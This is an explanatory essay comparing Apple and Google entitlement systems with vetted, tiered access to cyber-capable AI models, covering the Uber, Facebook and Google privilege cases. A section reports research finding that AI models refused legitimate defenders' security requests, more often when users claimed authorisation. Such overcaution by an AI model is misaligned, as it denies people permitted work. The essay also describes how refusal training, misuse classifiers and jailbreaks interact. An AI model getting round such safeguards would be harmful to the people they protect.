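# Entitlement systems as a model for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

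## What an entitlement is and why AI companies restrict some capabilities

An entitlement system is a set of rules and technical checks by which the maker of a platform decides who may use its most sensitive functions. Apple and Google have long run such systems on phones. Since February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have built something similar for cybersecurity work. They check who a customer is and give approved customers models that refuse fewer requests.

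A messaging app is useless if it can't read the text messages on a phone. Stalking apps and apps that steal the login codes banks send by text need the same access, so the request alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

A penetration tester is a specialist whom an organisation hires to attack its own systems and find the weak points. The tester might ask an AI model for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and a criminal would make the request in the same words. The tester wants the exploit because without one it is hard to show that the flaw matters or that a repair has fixed it.

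OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request of this kind, for an exploit of a published flaw in a web-programming tool called React Server Components. GPT‑5.5 with its ordinary settings refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a customer whom OpenAI had approved as a defender, GPT‑5.5 wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. GPT‑5.5 refused a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live web address, even for the approved customer, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which is open to a smaller group under stricter checks, built the attack. The wording of each request was the same every time, so the different responses depended on who OpenAI believed was asking.

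### Entitlements, permissions and grants

Apple's reference page for developers, *Entitlements*, defines an entitlement as a right or privilege that gives a program particular capabilities. An app carries its entitlements in its code signature, a cryptographic seal on the software. They range from trivial ones, such as letting players compare scores on a leaderboard, to far-reaching ones, such as letting a rival app store install other apps. Developers can declare many entitlements themselves in Apple's programming tools. For others, called managed entitlements, a developer must send Apple a request, and Apple must assign the entitlement before an app can use it.

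Android, Google's phone system, has permissions instead. A permission is a named right that an app requests, such as READ_SMS for reading texts. The user grants some permissions, and some of those also need approval from Google Play, Google's app store. Android reserves others for software signed by the phone's maker.

Neither word fits an AI model very well, so a few broader terms are useful. A grant is a decision to give a named holder, which may be a person, a company or an app, a capability that is closed to others. The scope of a grant is the set of functions, users, purposes and systems it covers, and how long it lasts. Vetting means checking who an applicant is and what they want the capability for before making the grant. Revocation means withdrawing the grant, including the technical step that makes the withdrawal take effect.

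### Consent, approval and payment

A platform's grant of an entitlement is separate from the user's consent, which an app requests through a pop-up, such as the one asking to use a phone's camera. Apple requires an app that controls the lights and locks in a home to have both an entitlement and the user's explicit consent. Similarly, Google's *Preview* (2026), which sets out the Google Play policy on sensitive data, lets an app ask to read texts only if it is the phone's default texting app or assistant and needs the texts for its main purpose. The app must still ask the user and respect a refusal.

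The two checks guard against different failures. Users know whether they want an app to read their texts, but they can't see what its maker will do with the texts afterwards. Google can examine the app once for everyone and forbid its maker to sell the data, but it doesn't know what each user wants.

Consent offers much less protection when a customer asks for an exploit. The customer consents, but the exploit may harm the owner of whatever machine it is later used on, and nobody asks that owner. Preventing harm therefore depends almost entirely on the company's approval.

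A customer also cannot buy that approval with a better subscription. OpenAI and Anthropic both use access tiers, each with its own vetting, permitted work and safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to have a paid plan, but they must also verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. All paid plans for individuals lead to the lowest tier, whatever their price. OpenAI likewise lists a customer's plan, identity check and hardware security keys as separate requirements.

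### How a model's safeguards work

AI companies restrict help with cybersecurity because their models have become good at it. Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a programme for defenders of critical software, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

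Anthropic first withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. The alternative is to release a model with safeguards, which are measures that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later, it judged its new safeguards sufficient and released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone.

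These safeguards have two main layers. The first is part of the model itself, which the company trains to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes training meant to keep the model refusing even when users disguise their purpose or attempt a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards.

The other layer consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse and can override the model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older, less capable model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. OpenAI checks the output of its GPT‑5.6 models as they generate it. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, then withhold the answer if the review finds a violation.

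Both layers also stop defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer planning to repair the code or from someone planning to break into it. A company therefore has to choose between blocking some legitimate requests and allowing some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier then tends to reach harmless material rather than dangerous material. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

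At launch, the company said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a safeguard. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits, so it is little help in estimating how often a security team triggered the classifiers.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They used 2,390 prompts that students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate. The three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT‑4o and Llama‑3.3‑70B, all date from 2024. Together they refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. The rate reached 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points in advance), but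 the models refused no requests about reading logs.

Surprisingly, the models refused more often when students said they were authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, and 11.6% when they said nothing like this. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something that sounded risky, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statement, the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop might come from simply asking again.

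The percentages are out of date because the models predate the safeguards and access programmes of 2026, but the underlying difficulty remains. Anybody can type "I am authorised", and attackers do, so a safeguard that accepted the phrase would be worthless. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a common jailbreak trick. Somebody has to check a claim of authority outside the conversation before it can count, which is the purpose of vetting.

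### Relaxing a safeguard for one customer

Once a company has vetted a customer, it can relax either layer, fully or partly. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work, which is useful for both defence and attack, but not on activities such as writing ransomware, which have almost no honest purpose.

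Switching off a classifier leaves the model unchanged, so it is simpler than changing a trained refusal, which generally requires a company to train another version of the model. Anthropic used the simpler method in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with the classifiers running, and a small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

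OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has figures that separate the effects of the two changes. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for defenders. Its Blue tier removes the outer checks from GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and its Red tier offers GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less. OpenAI put a set of advanced requests to the models, for such things as bypassing a login or linking several exploits into one attack:

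| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer layer alone achieved almost nothing on these requests, because the model's own training still made it refuse. OpenAI drew the test from the most sensitive kind of work and recommends the Blue tier for more ordinary tasks, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, so the result doesn't show that Blue is pointless. The test also measures how often a model completes a request, not how good the answer is.

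### The five steps of a grant

On a phone or an AI service, a grant involves five steps.

1. Application. The would-be holder asks, and the company vets. Google wants a declaration form that explains why an app needs the texts. Anthropic wants a government photo ID from an individual, and a legal name, address and registration number from an organisation.

2. Scope. The company fixes what the grant covers. An app with access to texts may not use them for advertising. A security firm that Anthropic has approved may work on its own systems, but needs a separate approval before it serves clients.

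3. Enforcement. Some technical mechanism makes the capability work for the holder and for nobody else. On an iPhone that mechanism starts from the code signature. For customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI has the account's owner switch on a particular project, and each request from that project then names the access tier.

4. Monitoring. The company watches what the holder does with the capability. Anthropic generally requires customers in its programme to give up zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI company does not store a customer's prompts and answers, although it exempts some organisations. At OpenAI a flagged request can lead to a review of the whole account, since a pattern across many conversations may reveal an attacker where a single question would not.

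5. Revocation, with any appeal. An app must stop reading texts as soon as the user makes another app the default. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Its earlier rules also offered an appeal form, because the company expected to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake.

### Timeline of the AI cases, February to October 2026

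- 5 February: OpenAI begins a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, its first programme for vetted defenders.
- 7 April: Anthropic launches Project Glasswing and shares Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations.
- 14 April: OpenAI adds further access tiers and a specialised model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber.
- 7 May: OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.
- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations; the US government issues an executive order on advanced AI and security.
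- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department uses export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 26 June: The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- 26 June: OpenAI releases GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 partners whom the government had approved individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).
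- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls, and Anthropic restores Fable 5 the next day.
- 9 July: OpenAI begins the public release of GPT‑5.6 Sol after government approval, Quartz (2026) reported.
- 10 August: OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.
- 6 October: Anthropic replaces the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers.

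## How Apple grants and enforces restricted entitlements

Family Controls is a managed entitlement that lets an iPhone app block other apps and websites, or allow them only at set hours. Parents install such apps on their children's phones, and many adults use them to stay off social media. Apple must approve the developer before the app can go on sale, which it doesn't require for every entitlement.

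### Open, managed and private entitlements

Developers can switch on some entitlements themselves. One lets people log in to an app with their Apple account. Another, for HealthKit, lets an app request access to the health data on a phone. Although that data is sensitive, Apple relies for its protection on the user's consent and on App Review, its inspection of each app before release.

Besides Family Controls, managed entitlements cover apps for a car's built-in screen, drivers for USB hardware, and critical alerts, which make a sound even when the phone is on silent. Apple's conditions for approval can be exact. On Apple's developer forums, the developer of Newton Mail listed the four requirements for a default email app. The app must declare that it handles email links, open a new message with the address filled in when someone taps one, send to any address, and accept mail from any sender.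 A reviewer can check all four by using the app for a few minutes. Family Controls is harder to judge, because the harm depends on whose phone the app is on and who is in charge of it.

Apple reserves private entitlements for its own software. It offers no request form for them and leaves them out of its public list. Many have names that begin with "com.apple.private". One lets an Apple program read protected data, such as contacts, without asking the user for consent. Another lets a program run outside the sandbox, which keeps each app away from other apps' files. An outside company can get a private entitlement only if Apple makes an exception, as it did for Uber.

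### Requesting Family Controls

Apple calls a feature that may need one or more entitlements a capability. The Account Holder, the person legally responsible for a developer's membership, requests access to it. In an organisation, nobody else may apply, according to Apple's *Request access to managed capabilities*. The Account Holder opens the app's entry on Apple's developer website, finds the capability under the Capability Requests tab and fills in a form. The tab, which Apple added in June 2025, also shows the status of each request and any notes from Apple. For Family Controls, Apple's staff have also sent developers to a separate web form.

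The article *Why is the Family Controls API entitlement request stuck in review*, by a consultant who sells help with these requests, plausibly explains what Apple is deciding. The functions that let a parent block TikTok on a child's phone would be spyware on the phone of an adult who hadn't agreed to them. Apple can't tell these uses apart from the app's code, so it reads the developer's written explanation. The consultant says Apple has rejected apps that looked like tools for monitoring employees.

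Applicants seem to know this. The developer of SHIELD, a Brazilian app for locking one's own apps in case a thief takes the phone, promised in *Family Controls (Distribution)* (2026) that only the phone's owner would operthe app, no data would go to advertisers or data brokers, and no organisation would deploy it. The last promise matters because Apple's terms forbid the use of Family Controls "in organizational settings", as another developer noted on Apple's *Family Controls* forum. That developer was planning a focus app for employers to offer their staff. Employees would choose which apps to block and when, and the employer would see only whether a focus session was on or off. The developer asked Apple whether the terms would forbid even this.

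According to Apple's *Configuring Family Controls*, members of the developer programme can use the Family Controls entitlement during development without approval, but need approval before releasing an app through the App Store or TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps. Development copies run only on devices that the developer has registered, so a bad app can't spread far. Developers can also find out whether their idea works before they apply.

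The drawback is that developers may finish an app and then learn that they can't release it. In *Family Controls entitlement missing from Distribution Provisioning Profile*, a developer describes a study app that blocked distractions on a real phone but couldn't be prepared for the App Store with Apple's tools. The developer had to ask on the forum whether approval was necessary, and an Apple engineer confirmed that it was. Apple approves some other capabilities only for certain kinds of distribution, according to its *Provisioning with capabilities*, so an approval for testing may not extend to a public release.

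Apple has also changed who receives the grant. It used to approve Family Controls for individual App IDs. An App ID identifies one program by a code for the developer's team followed by a name for the program. A screen-time app usually includes several helper programs called extensions, such as one that tracks the schedule and one that draws the screen covering a blocked app. Each extension has its own App ID and needed its own approval. About two months before exam season, the developer of a Turkish app for students preparing for university entrance exams reported in *FamilyControls distribution entitlement pending for 10+ days* (2026) that Apple had approved the main app but not its extensions, which made the approval useless.

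In reply, Apple told the developer to apply again, because an approval now covers the whole team. This saves developers from applying for each app, but it makes the grant much wider. A team that won approval for a parental-control app can now add Family Controls to another app that Apple didn't know about when it gave approval, and App Review becomes the main check on the new app. Any team member with access to the relevant part of Apple's website can add the capability. Students working under a university's account, however, may not use such grants unless Apple agrees in writing.

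### From approval to a running app

An approval starts as an entry in Apple's records and reaches a phone through code signing. A developer signs an app with a secret cryptographic key, and Apple issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to that developer. The signature covers the app's code and its list of entitlements, so changing either afterwards invalidates the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the app and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the developer had a right to the entitlements, because the developer wrote the list.

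That evidence comes from a provisioning profile, a file that Apple creates and signs with its own key. According to Apple's *TN3125*, a technical note for developers, a profile fixes five things:

- who may sign the app, by listing the developers' certificates
- which app they may sign, usually a single App ID
- where the app may run, which for a development profile means a list of particular devices
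- how long the profile lasts, typically no more than a year
- which entitlements the app may claim.

Once Apple has approved Family Controls and the developer has enabled it for an App ID, new profiles for that App ID include the entitlement. The developer then signs the app again with the new profile. An app may claim fewer entitlements than its profile allows, but not more. When someone opens a development copy, the iPhone verifies Apple's signature on the profile and checks the app's entitlements against it. An app that claims Family Controls without a profile that allows it doesn't run.

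Macs are less strict, in that a Mac app can claim some entitlements without a profile, such as those that confine it to a sandbox. Restricted entitlements still need a profile. Apple gives the example of the keychain, where apps store passwords. A profile must authorise access, so one developer can't impersonate another's app and take its passwords. A developer reported on Apple's forums that a Mac wouldn't launch an app that claimed access to the notes in people's contacts but had no profile.

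When a developer submits an app to the App Store, Apple compares the app's signature with its profile and then signs the app again. The copy that customers download contains no profile. Their phones rely on Apple's signature, so they don't repeat the comparison.

iOS also checks entitlements while an app is running. When the app asks to block a game, for example, the part of iOS that does the blocking first checks the app's signature for the Family Controls entitlement. The app also needs consent, which on a child's phone must come from a parent whose Apple account is in the same family group as the child's.

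Even then, when a user picks apps to block, iOS gives the blocking app coded tokens instead of those apps' names. According to the consultant's article, the blocking app can display a report of how long someone spent on each app, but can't read the numbers in it or send them anywhere. Apple has a separate entitlement for access to the numbers, which also requires the user's permission. Because these powers are separate, an app that only needs to block games doesn't have to be trusted with a record of its user's app use.

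### Delays, refusals and missing approvals

Most public evidence about how entitlement requests go comes from posts on Apple's forums. Each post is one person's account, which Apple may not have answered, and people rarely post about requests that go smoothly. The posts can therefore show what sometimes goes wrong, but not how often.

Baker_build, in *Family Controls (Distribution) entitlement*, reported that Apple had approved four requests in about a day, but others waited much longer. When jed-lahrim (2026), in *Family Controls (Distribution) Request Pending for More Than 4 Days*, asked whether the delay was normal, an Apple engineer replied, "We are working on the backlog." *Reply to No Response for Family Controls Distribution Entitlement Request* (2026) describes a wait of about a month and a half by May 2026. *Reply to 4+ weeks of waiting for Family Controls Entitlement* describes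 a wait of over two months, during which the developer contacted Apple's support staff every week and was told each time that Apple set no deadline for these requests.

Developers have reported similar waits for entitlements other than Family Controls. The maker of a program for saving recordings from old tape cameras wrote on Apple's forums in October 2026 that its requests for a driver entitlement had been pending for nine weeks. A maker of Wi-Fi hardware said that Apple had asked for its Account Holder to repeat a request first sent in August. The Account Holder did so in September, but when a colleague followed up in October, Apple again asked to hear from the Account Holder.

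Apple can refuse a request without giving a reason. In *Comment on 3+ weeks of waiting for Family Controls entitlement* (2023), a small start-up says that Apple turned it down "for no reason" after nearly four months. Apple's support staff had told another developer in the discussion that the review takes longer because of the access the entitlement gives. That is a fair reason for a slow decision, but a developer refused without explanation can't tell whether to change the app, rewrite the request or give up. A refusal can also be a competition problem, because Apple's own Screen Time competes with many of these apps.

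Some developers got their approval and still couldn't use it:

- The developer of a prayer app received an approval email, but Apple's website went on showing the request as "Submitted", according to *Family Controls (Distribution) approved via email but portal still shows "Submitted"*.
- Andreas (2025), in *Reply to Need com.apple.developer.managed-settings entitlement*, described asking for an entitlement to read the name that a user has given a device. Apple approved it twice, and both times the option to switch it on never appeared.
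- A company that makes a school exam app found its entitlement in the development profile but not in the one for distribution. Apple's automatic signing tool produced a correct profile, but the company's security policy didn't allow the tool, as it explained in *com.apple.developer.automatic-assessment-configuration entitlement missing from manually downloaded Distribution/InHouse Provisioning Profile*.
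- The maker of a USB device sent Apple a mistaken request and then a corrected one. After ten weeks, Apple approved the mistaken one.

Some of these problems may be misunderstandings. In *FamilyControls Distribution entitlement*, Sidebottom (2026) had waited three weeks for Apple to apply an approval to two extensions. Apple replied that the approval covered the whole team, so the extensions already had it. In *Provisioning profile missing com.apple.developer.family-controls entitlement despite approved capability*, a developer decoded a new profile and found a related entitlement but not the main one. An Apple engineer found the approval correctly recorded for all four of the app's programs and asked the developer to make another profile and check again.

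Apple keeps the decision, the team's account, the App ID and the profile as separate records, and an approval has no effect until they all match. A mismatch can also arise at App Review. In July 2026, the developer of a focus app received an automated message saying the app lacked the Family Controls entitlement, and the review stopped. The developer examined the submitted file and found the entitlement in all four of its programs. According to the developer, Apple still hadn't assigned a reviewer two weeks after receiving a revised version.

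These faults are costly for the developers, but they are safe for everyone else: when the records disagree, the app doesn't get the capability.

### Psychic Paper

In May 2020, a security researcher known as Siguza published a flaw that let an iPhone app claim entitlements it had not been granted. Siguza named the flaw Psychic Paper, after the blank card in *Doctor Who* that shows people whatever credentials its owner wants them to see.

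At the time, iOS stored an app's entitlements as text in XML, a common format for structured data. It had several parsers, or programs that read such text, which gave the same results for properly written files but could give different results for malformed ones. An app with a malformed file could therefore pass the check against its profile and still receive extra entitlements, because iOS used one parser for the check and another to determine the app's powers.

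Those powers included private entitlements. An app could leave its sandbox and read other apps' files, although an attacker first had to get a signed app onto the phone. Careful vetting could not prevent this, because the attacker never had to apply for the entitlements. Checking Apple's approvals would not have revealed the problem either, because they were all in order. Someone had to examine the apps, or the code that checked them, to find it.

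Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 13.5 later that month. Since iOS 15, Apple has also required each profile to contain a copy in DER, a binary format, and the phone treats that copy as authoritative. DER allows only one valid way to write each piece of data, so two parsers are much less likely to interpret the same data differently.

### What Apple can revoke

Apple can withdraw a single entitlement, a signing certificate, a whole developer account or its approval of one Mac app. The effects differ a great deal:

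| What Apple withdraws | How the withdrawal takes effect | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| An entitlement | New profiles leave it out | New versions that claim it |
| A certificate | Devices check the certificate with Apple | Every app that depends on it, outside the App Store |
| A developer account | Apple ends access to its signing tools and removes the developer's apps from sale | New apps, updates and downloads |
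| Approval of a Mac app | Macs receive notice of the withdrawal from Apple | One version of one app |

Withdrawing an entitlement is the narrowest step Apple can take against a developer, and the contract lets Apple do this at any time, without notice or liability. But the effect on phones is slow, because an installed App Store app carries Apple's own signature and has no profile to expire. It normally keeps the entitlement until an update replaces the app. If the feature depends on one of Apple's online services, Apple can cut it off sooner by refusing the app's requests.

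Newton Mail seems to have lost its grant for the default-mail entitlement by accident. Its developer said on Apple's forums that the app had held the entitlement for years and that its January 2024 profile still included it. In 2026, Apple's tools would not include the entitlement in a new profile, and support staff said that Newton didn't have the grant. The developer blamed Apple's move to a new system for recording approvals. The developer was trying to build the next version and did not report that existing users had lost the feature.

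Revoking a certificate can do far more damage, depending on how the app reached its users. App Store copies keep working because Apple has replaced the developer's signature with its own, though the developer needs a new certificate to submit updates. Companies can also distribute in-house apps to their staff outside the store. iPhones periodically check those apps' certificates with Apple, and once Apple revokes a certificate, every app that relies on it stops opening. A large company may have dozens of these apps. Apple revoked Facebook's and Google's certificates in 2019. Apple's developer agreement also lets it notify users directly when it thinks their privacy, safety or security requires it, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Certificate Revocation Clause in Contracts*.

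When Apple closes a developer's account, all future work under that account stops, including work on apps that complied with Apple's rules. The grounds can be administrative, and under the agreement, failing to answer Apple's questions about the developer's identity may be enough. Copies already on people's phones generally keep running but get no updates, so their security flaws may go unfixed. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed in 2008 that the company could also take the stronger step of disabling installed iPhone apps remotely.

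On the Mac, Apple can block a single version of an app without disabling the developer's other apps. Developers who distribute Mac apps outside the App Store send them to Apple for notarisation, an automated scan for malicious software. If an app passes, Apple issues a ticket for that exact version. If the app later proves harmful, Apple can revoke the ticket, and Macs will refuse to open that version.

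Checks that depend on Apple's servers can delay apps when a server is slow. On 12 November 2020, the server that Macs use to check developers' certificates slowed down, and apps took minutes to open on Macs around the world. Macs that couldn't reach the server at all skipped the check and opened the app. This lets people keep working through an outage, but it also means that a revoked certificate can still work on a computer that is offline.

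## Uber, Facebook and Google: excessive or misused Apple privileges

In October 2017, a security researcher reported that Uber's iPhone app held a private entitlement that might have let it record the screen. In January 2019, reporters found that Facebook and Google were giving data-collecting apps to the public under a privilege that Apple reserves for apps used by a company's own employees. Apple had granted all of these privileges itself, to large companies it knew well, whereas Psychic Paper involved forgery.

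### Uber's screen-recording entitlement

The Next Web's *Uber app can secretly record your iPhone screen* (2017) reported that the entitlement's name began "com.apple.private.allow-explicit-graphics". Luca Todesco, a researcher who specialises in getting around the iPhone's restrictions, explained in Gizmodo's *Researchers* that it gave the app control of the framebuffer, the memory that holds the colour of every pixel on the screen. An app that can read the framebuffer can copy whatever the user is looking at, including passwords, and Uber's app could potentially have done so while running in the background. Gizmodo also said Apple might have confined the entitlement to Uber's own app, which would have made the danger much smaller. Apple had not answered reporters' questions when the story came out, so it is unclear how much access the entitlement gave.

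Uber said it needed the entitlement for maps. The first Apple Watch, released in 2015, was too weak to draw them, so the iPhone drew each map and sent the image to the watch. Developers had about four months to prepare apps before the watch went on sale, and an Apple executive demonstrated Uber's app on stage in March 2015. Rash (2017) states in *Uber Says It's Removing Secret Screen-Viewing Access to iOS Devices* that Apple made the exception for this demonstration. Gizmodo gives the tight deadline only as a possible reason for the exception.

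If the entitlement did give access to the whole screen, it was too broad from the start, because drawing a map for a watch doesn't require seeing other apps. It also stayed in the app too long. Uber said it had used the function only in version 8.2 and that later software from Apple had made it unnecessary, but the entitlement wasn't removed until October 2017, about two and a half years after the demonstration. Even unused, it was a risk, because somebody who broke into Uber's systems might have been able to use it. 9to5Mac (2017) pointed out that Apple itself advises developers to enable only the access they need, to limit the damage if an attacker takes over an app.

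Will Strafach, who ran a security company, found the entitlement. Anyone with a copy of an app can read the entitlements in its signature. Strafach had searched thousands of apps and found this entitlement only in Uber's and Apple's own. He also looked for signs that Uber had used it maliciously and found none. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because inspecting one version of an app can miss what an earlier version did.

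Uber was an odd choice for a unique exception, since Apple had left a very sensitive permission with a company it had caught breaking its rules. Earlier in 2017, the press had reported that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, once threatened to remove Uber from the App Store for tracking iPhones even after their owners had wiped them. Uber had also used software nicknamed "Hell" to track drivers who worked for both Uber and its rival Lyft.

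On 5 October 2017, an Uber spokesperson, Melanie Ensign, told Strafach on Twitter that Uber was removing the function. Two days later, Rash reported that an App Store update had removed it. Uber gave up the privilege after an outsider noticed it, and it is unclear whether Apple also withdrew its approval.

### Why enterprise certificates belong in the comparison

Companies distribute in-house apps through Apple's Developer Enterprise Program and sign them with an enterprise certificate. Apple's (2025) licence agreement allows members to deploy these apps "only for internal use by employees".

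An enterprise certificate is a right to distribute apps, not an entitlement, so it doesn't unlock the camera, the framebuffer or any other function of the phone. It is still a grant, because Apple chooses who receives it, limits what it can be used for and can revoke it. Apps distributed this way skip App Review, so Apple relies on the holder to give them only to its own staff.

Facebook had good reason to avoid App Review. It owned Onavo Protect, a VPN app (a VPN sends a phone's internet traffic through another company's servers). Onavo let Facebook see which rival apps were becoming popular, and Naked Security's *Facebook got 187,000 users' data with snoopy VPN app* (2019) reports that Facebook relied on this data in deciding to buy WhatsApp. In June 2018, Apple banned apps from collecting data about other apps, and in August it banned Onavo Protect from the App Store. Facebook's research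 app used a version of the same software, so Apple would almost certainly have rejected it.

### Facebook Research and Screenwise Meter

Facebook called its programme Project Atlas and the app Facebook Research. Outside contractors recruited people aged 13 to 35 in the United States and India, partly through advertisements on Snapchat and Instagram. One advertisement showed a teenager with hundred-dollar bills falling from the sky. Participants received up to $20 a month in gift cards. The contractors told them to keep the programme confidential, according to the BBC's *Facebook adviser criticises 'lax' child checks*, although Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said there was nothing secret about it.

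Three US senators (2019) described how the app collected data in a letter to Cook. The app set up a VPN that sent all of the phone's traffic through Facebook's servers. Most of that traffic is normally encrypted, so the app also installed a root certificate, which is unrelated to Apple's enterprise certificate, to let Facebook read it. A phone trusts a website's encryption when an authority on the phone's approved list vouches for the site. The root certificate added Facebook to that list, so Facebook could pose as another website, decrypt what the phone sent and pass it on to the real site.

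In principle this exposed private messages, emails, web browsing and bank account logins. Facebook told the BBC that it had designed the app to learn how people used apps, not to collect the content of their messages. It later conceded that it hadn't reviewed all the data to see whether it included health or financial information, and said it had deleted the data on individual users.

Facebook paid participants who had agreed to take part, but their friends, whose messages and photos also passed through its servers, had not agreed to anything. The teenagers' consent is also doubtful. Facebook first told reporters that under 5% of participants were teenagers, all with signed parental consent forms. About five weeks later, in answers to Senator Mark Warner, it put the share at about 18% and admitted that its contractors had not required signed forms, as Gizmodo's *Surprise! Facebook Low-Balled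 the Percentage of Teens It Paid to Install Spyware* recounts. The lower figure had counted only people who were taking part at the time. Some teenagers had only ticked a box to say that a parent agreed. A BBC reporter signed up as a 14-year-old boy without giving any proof of consent, which Facebook blamed on a contractor's error.

Facebook eventually told another senator, Richard Blumenthal, that it had collected data from 187,000 people, of whom 31,000 were in the United States. About 34,000 were teenagers, including 4,300 Americans.

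Google's app, Screenwise Meter, was part of a research programme that began in 2012. It also used a VPN and paid users in gift cards. Google said it had no access to encrypted data; if so, its app was much less intrusive than Facebook's. The programme had once let 13-year-olds join on their own, but by 2019 it accepted people under 18 only as part of a family group with adults from the same household. Google apologised and called its use of Apple's enterprise programme a mistake. Facebook defended its research and complained that reporters had ignored key facts.

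### Why Apple didn't notice

The technology news site TechCrunch reported on Facebook Research on 29 January 2019 and on Screenwise Meter soon afterwards. Apple appears to have learned of Facebook's app from the press, although Facebook had been collecting data since 2016. In a letter to senators that March, Apple said the app's provisioning profile was created on 19 April 2017, but it didn't know when Facebook had begun distributing the app or how many devices had run it, according to AppleInsider's *Facebook's defunct Research app gleaned private data from 187,000 users*.

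One reason may be that the research app shared a certificate, Firstpost (2019) reported, with Facebook's internal apps. An iPhone's periodic check of that certificate probably wouldn't distinguish the research app from an internal app for booking the staff shuttle. Counting devices could have helped, because apps signed only for a company's staff shouldn't be on many more phones than the staff could plausibly use.

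Apple knew about Uber's entitlement because it had approved it, but apparently had no reason to review the grant later. An expiry date would have forced Uber to explain in 2016 why it still needed the entitlement, and by Uber's own account it no longer did. An expiry date would have done much less to prevent Facebook's misuse, because Facebook had a genuine and continuing need for internal apps and could have renewed its certificate on that basis. To catch that misuse, Apple would have had to check who was installing the apps.

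Outsiders could find both problems because Strafach could read the entitlements in a public app and reporters could sign up for Facebook's programme. The three senators asked Apple whether it had checked for other apps that Facebook or Google had distributed in the same way. This was a fair question, because reporters have much less to find when a company privately recruits users for a misused enterprise app.

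### The cost of a broad revocation

Apple revoked Facebook's certificate the day after TechCrunch's first report, calling the distribution of the app to consumers "a clear breach of their agreement with Apple". It revoked Google's a day later. Both companies' App Store apps kept working, but their apps for staff stopped.

| | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apple revoked the certificate | Wednesday 30 January 2019 | Thursday 31 January 2019 |
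| Test versions that stopped | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger | Maps, Gmail, Hangouts |
| Staff apps that stopped | Workplace chat, transport, cafeteria orders | Transport, cafeteria |
| Apple restored access | Thursday 31 January | The same day, after about five hours |

AppleInsider's *Facebook issues memo on Apple Enterprise Certificate fiasco as employees vent frustration* reports that thousands of Facebook employees used the affected apps. For most of them the loss was an inconvenience, but losing the test versions was more serious because developers use them to find faults before releasing an update. *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, warned that the revocation could delay new versions of the main Facebook app. If the revocation had lasted for weeks, ordinary users might have had to wait for security fixes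 because of a research programme they knew nothing about.

Revocation also did little to undo the harm. Facebook and Google had already said they were withdrawing their iPhone apps, though Gizmodo later reported that Apple had forced Facebook's withdrawal. Revocation couldn't retrieve the data Facebook already held, and it didn't affect Android, where Facebook Research ran for nearly another month.

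One argument for such a blunt penalty is that Facebook had broken the rules for years, and losing only the research app would merely have brought it into compliance. Strafach told Bloomberg that Facebook would now suffer consequences "for the first time in a while". A company that could lose all its internal apps also has a strong reason to monitor how its research department uses the certificate.

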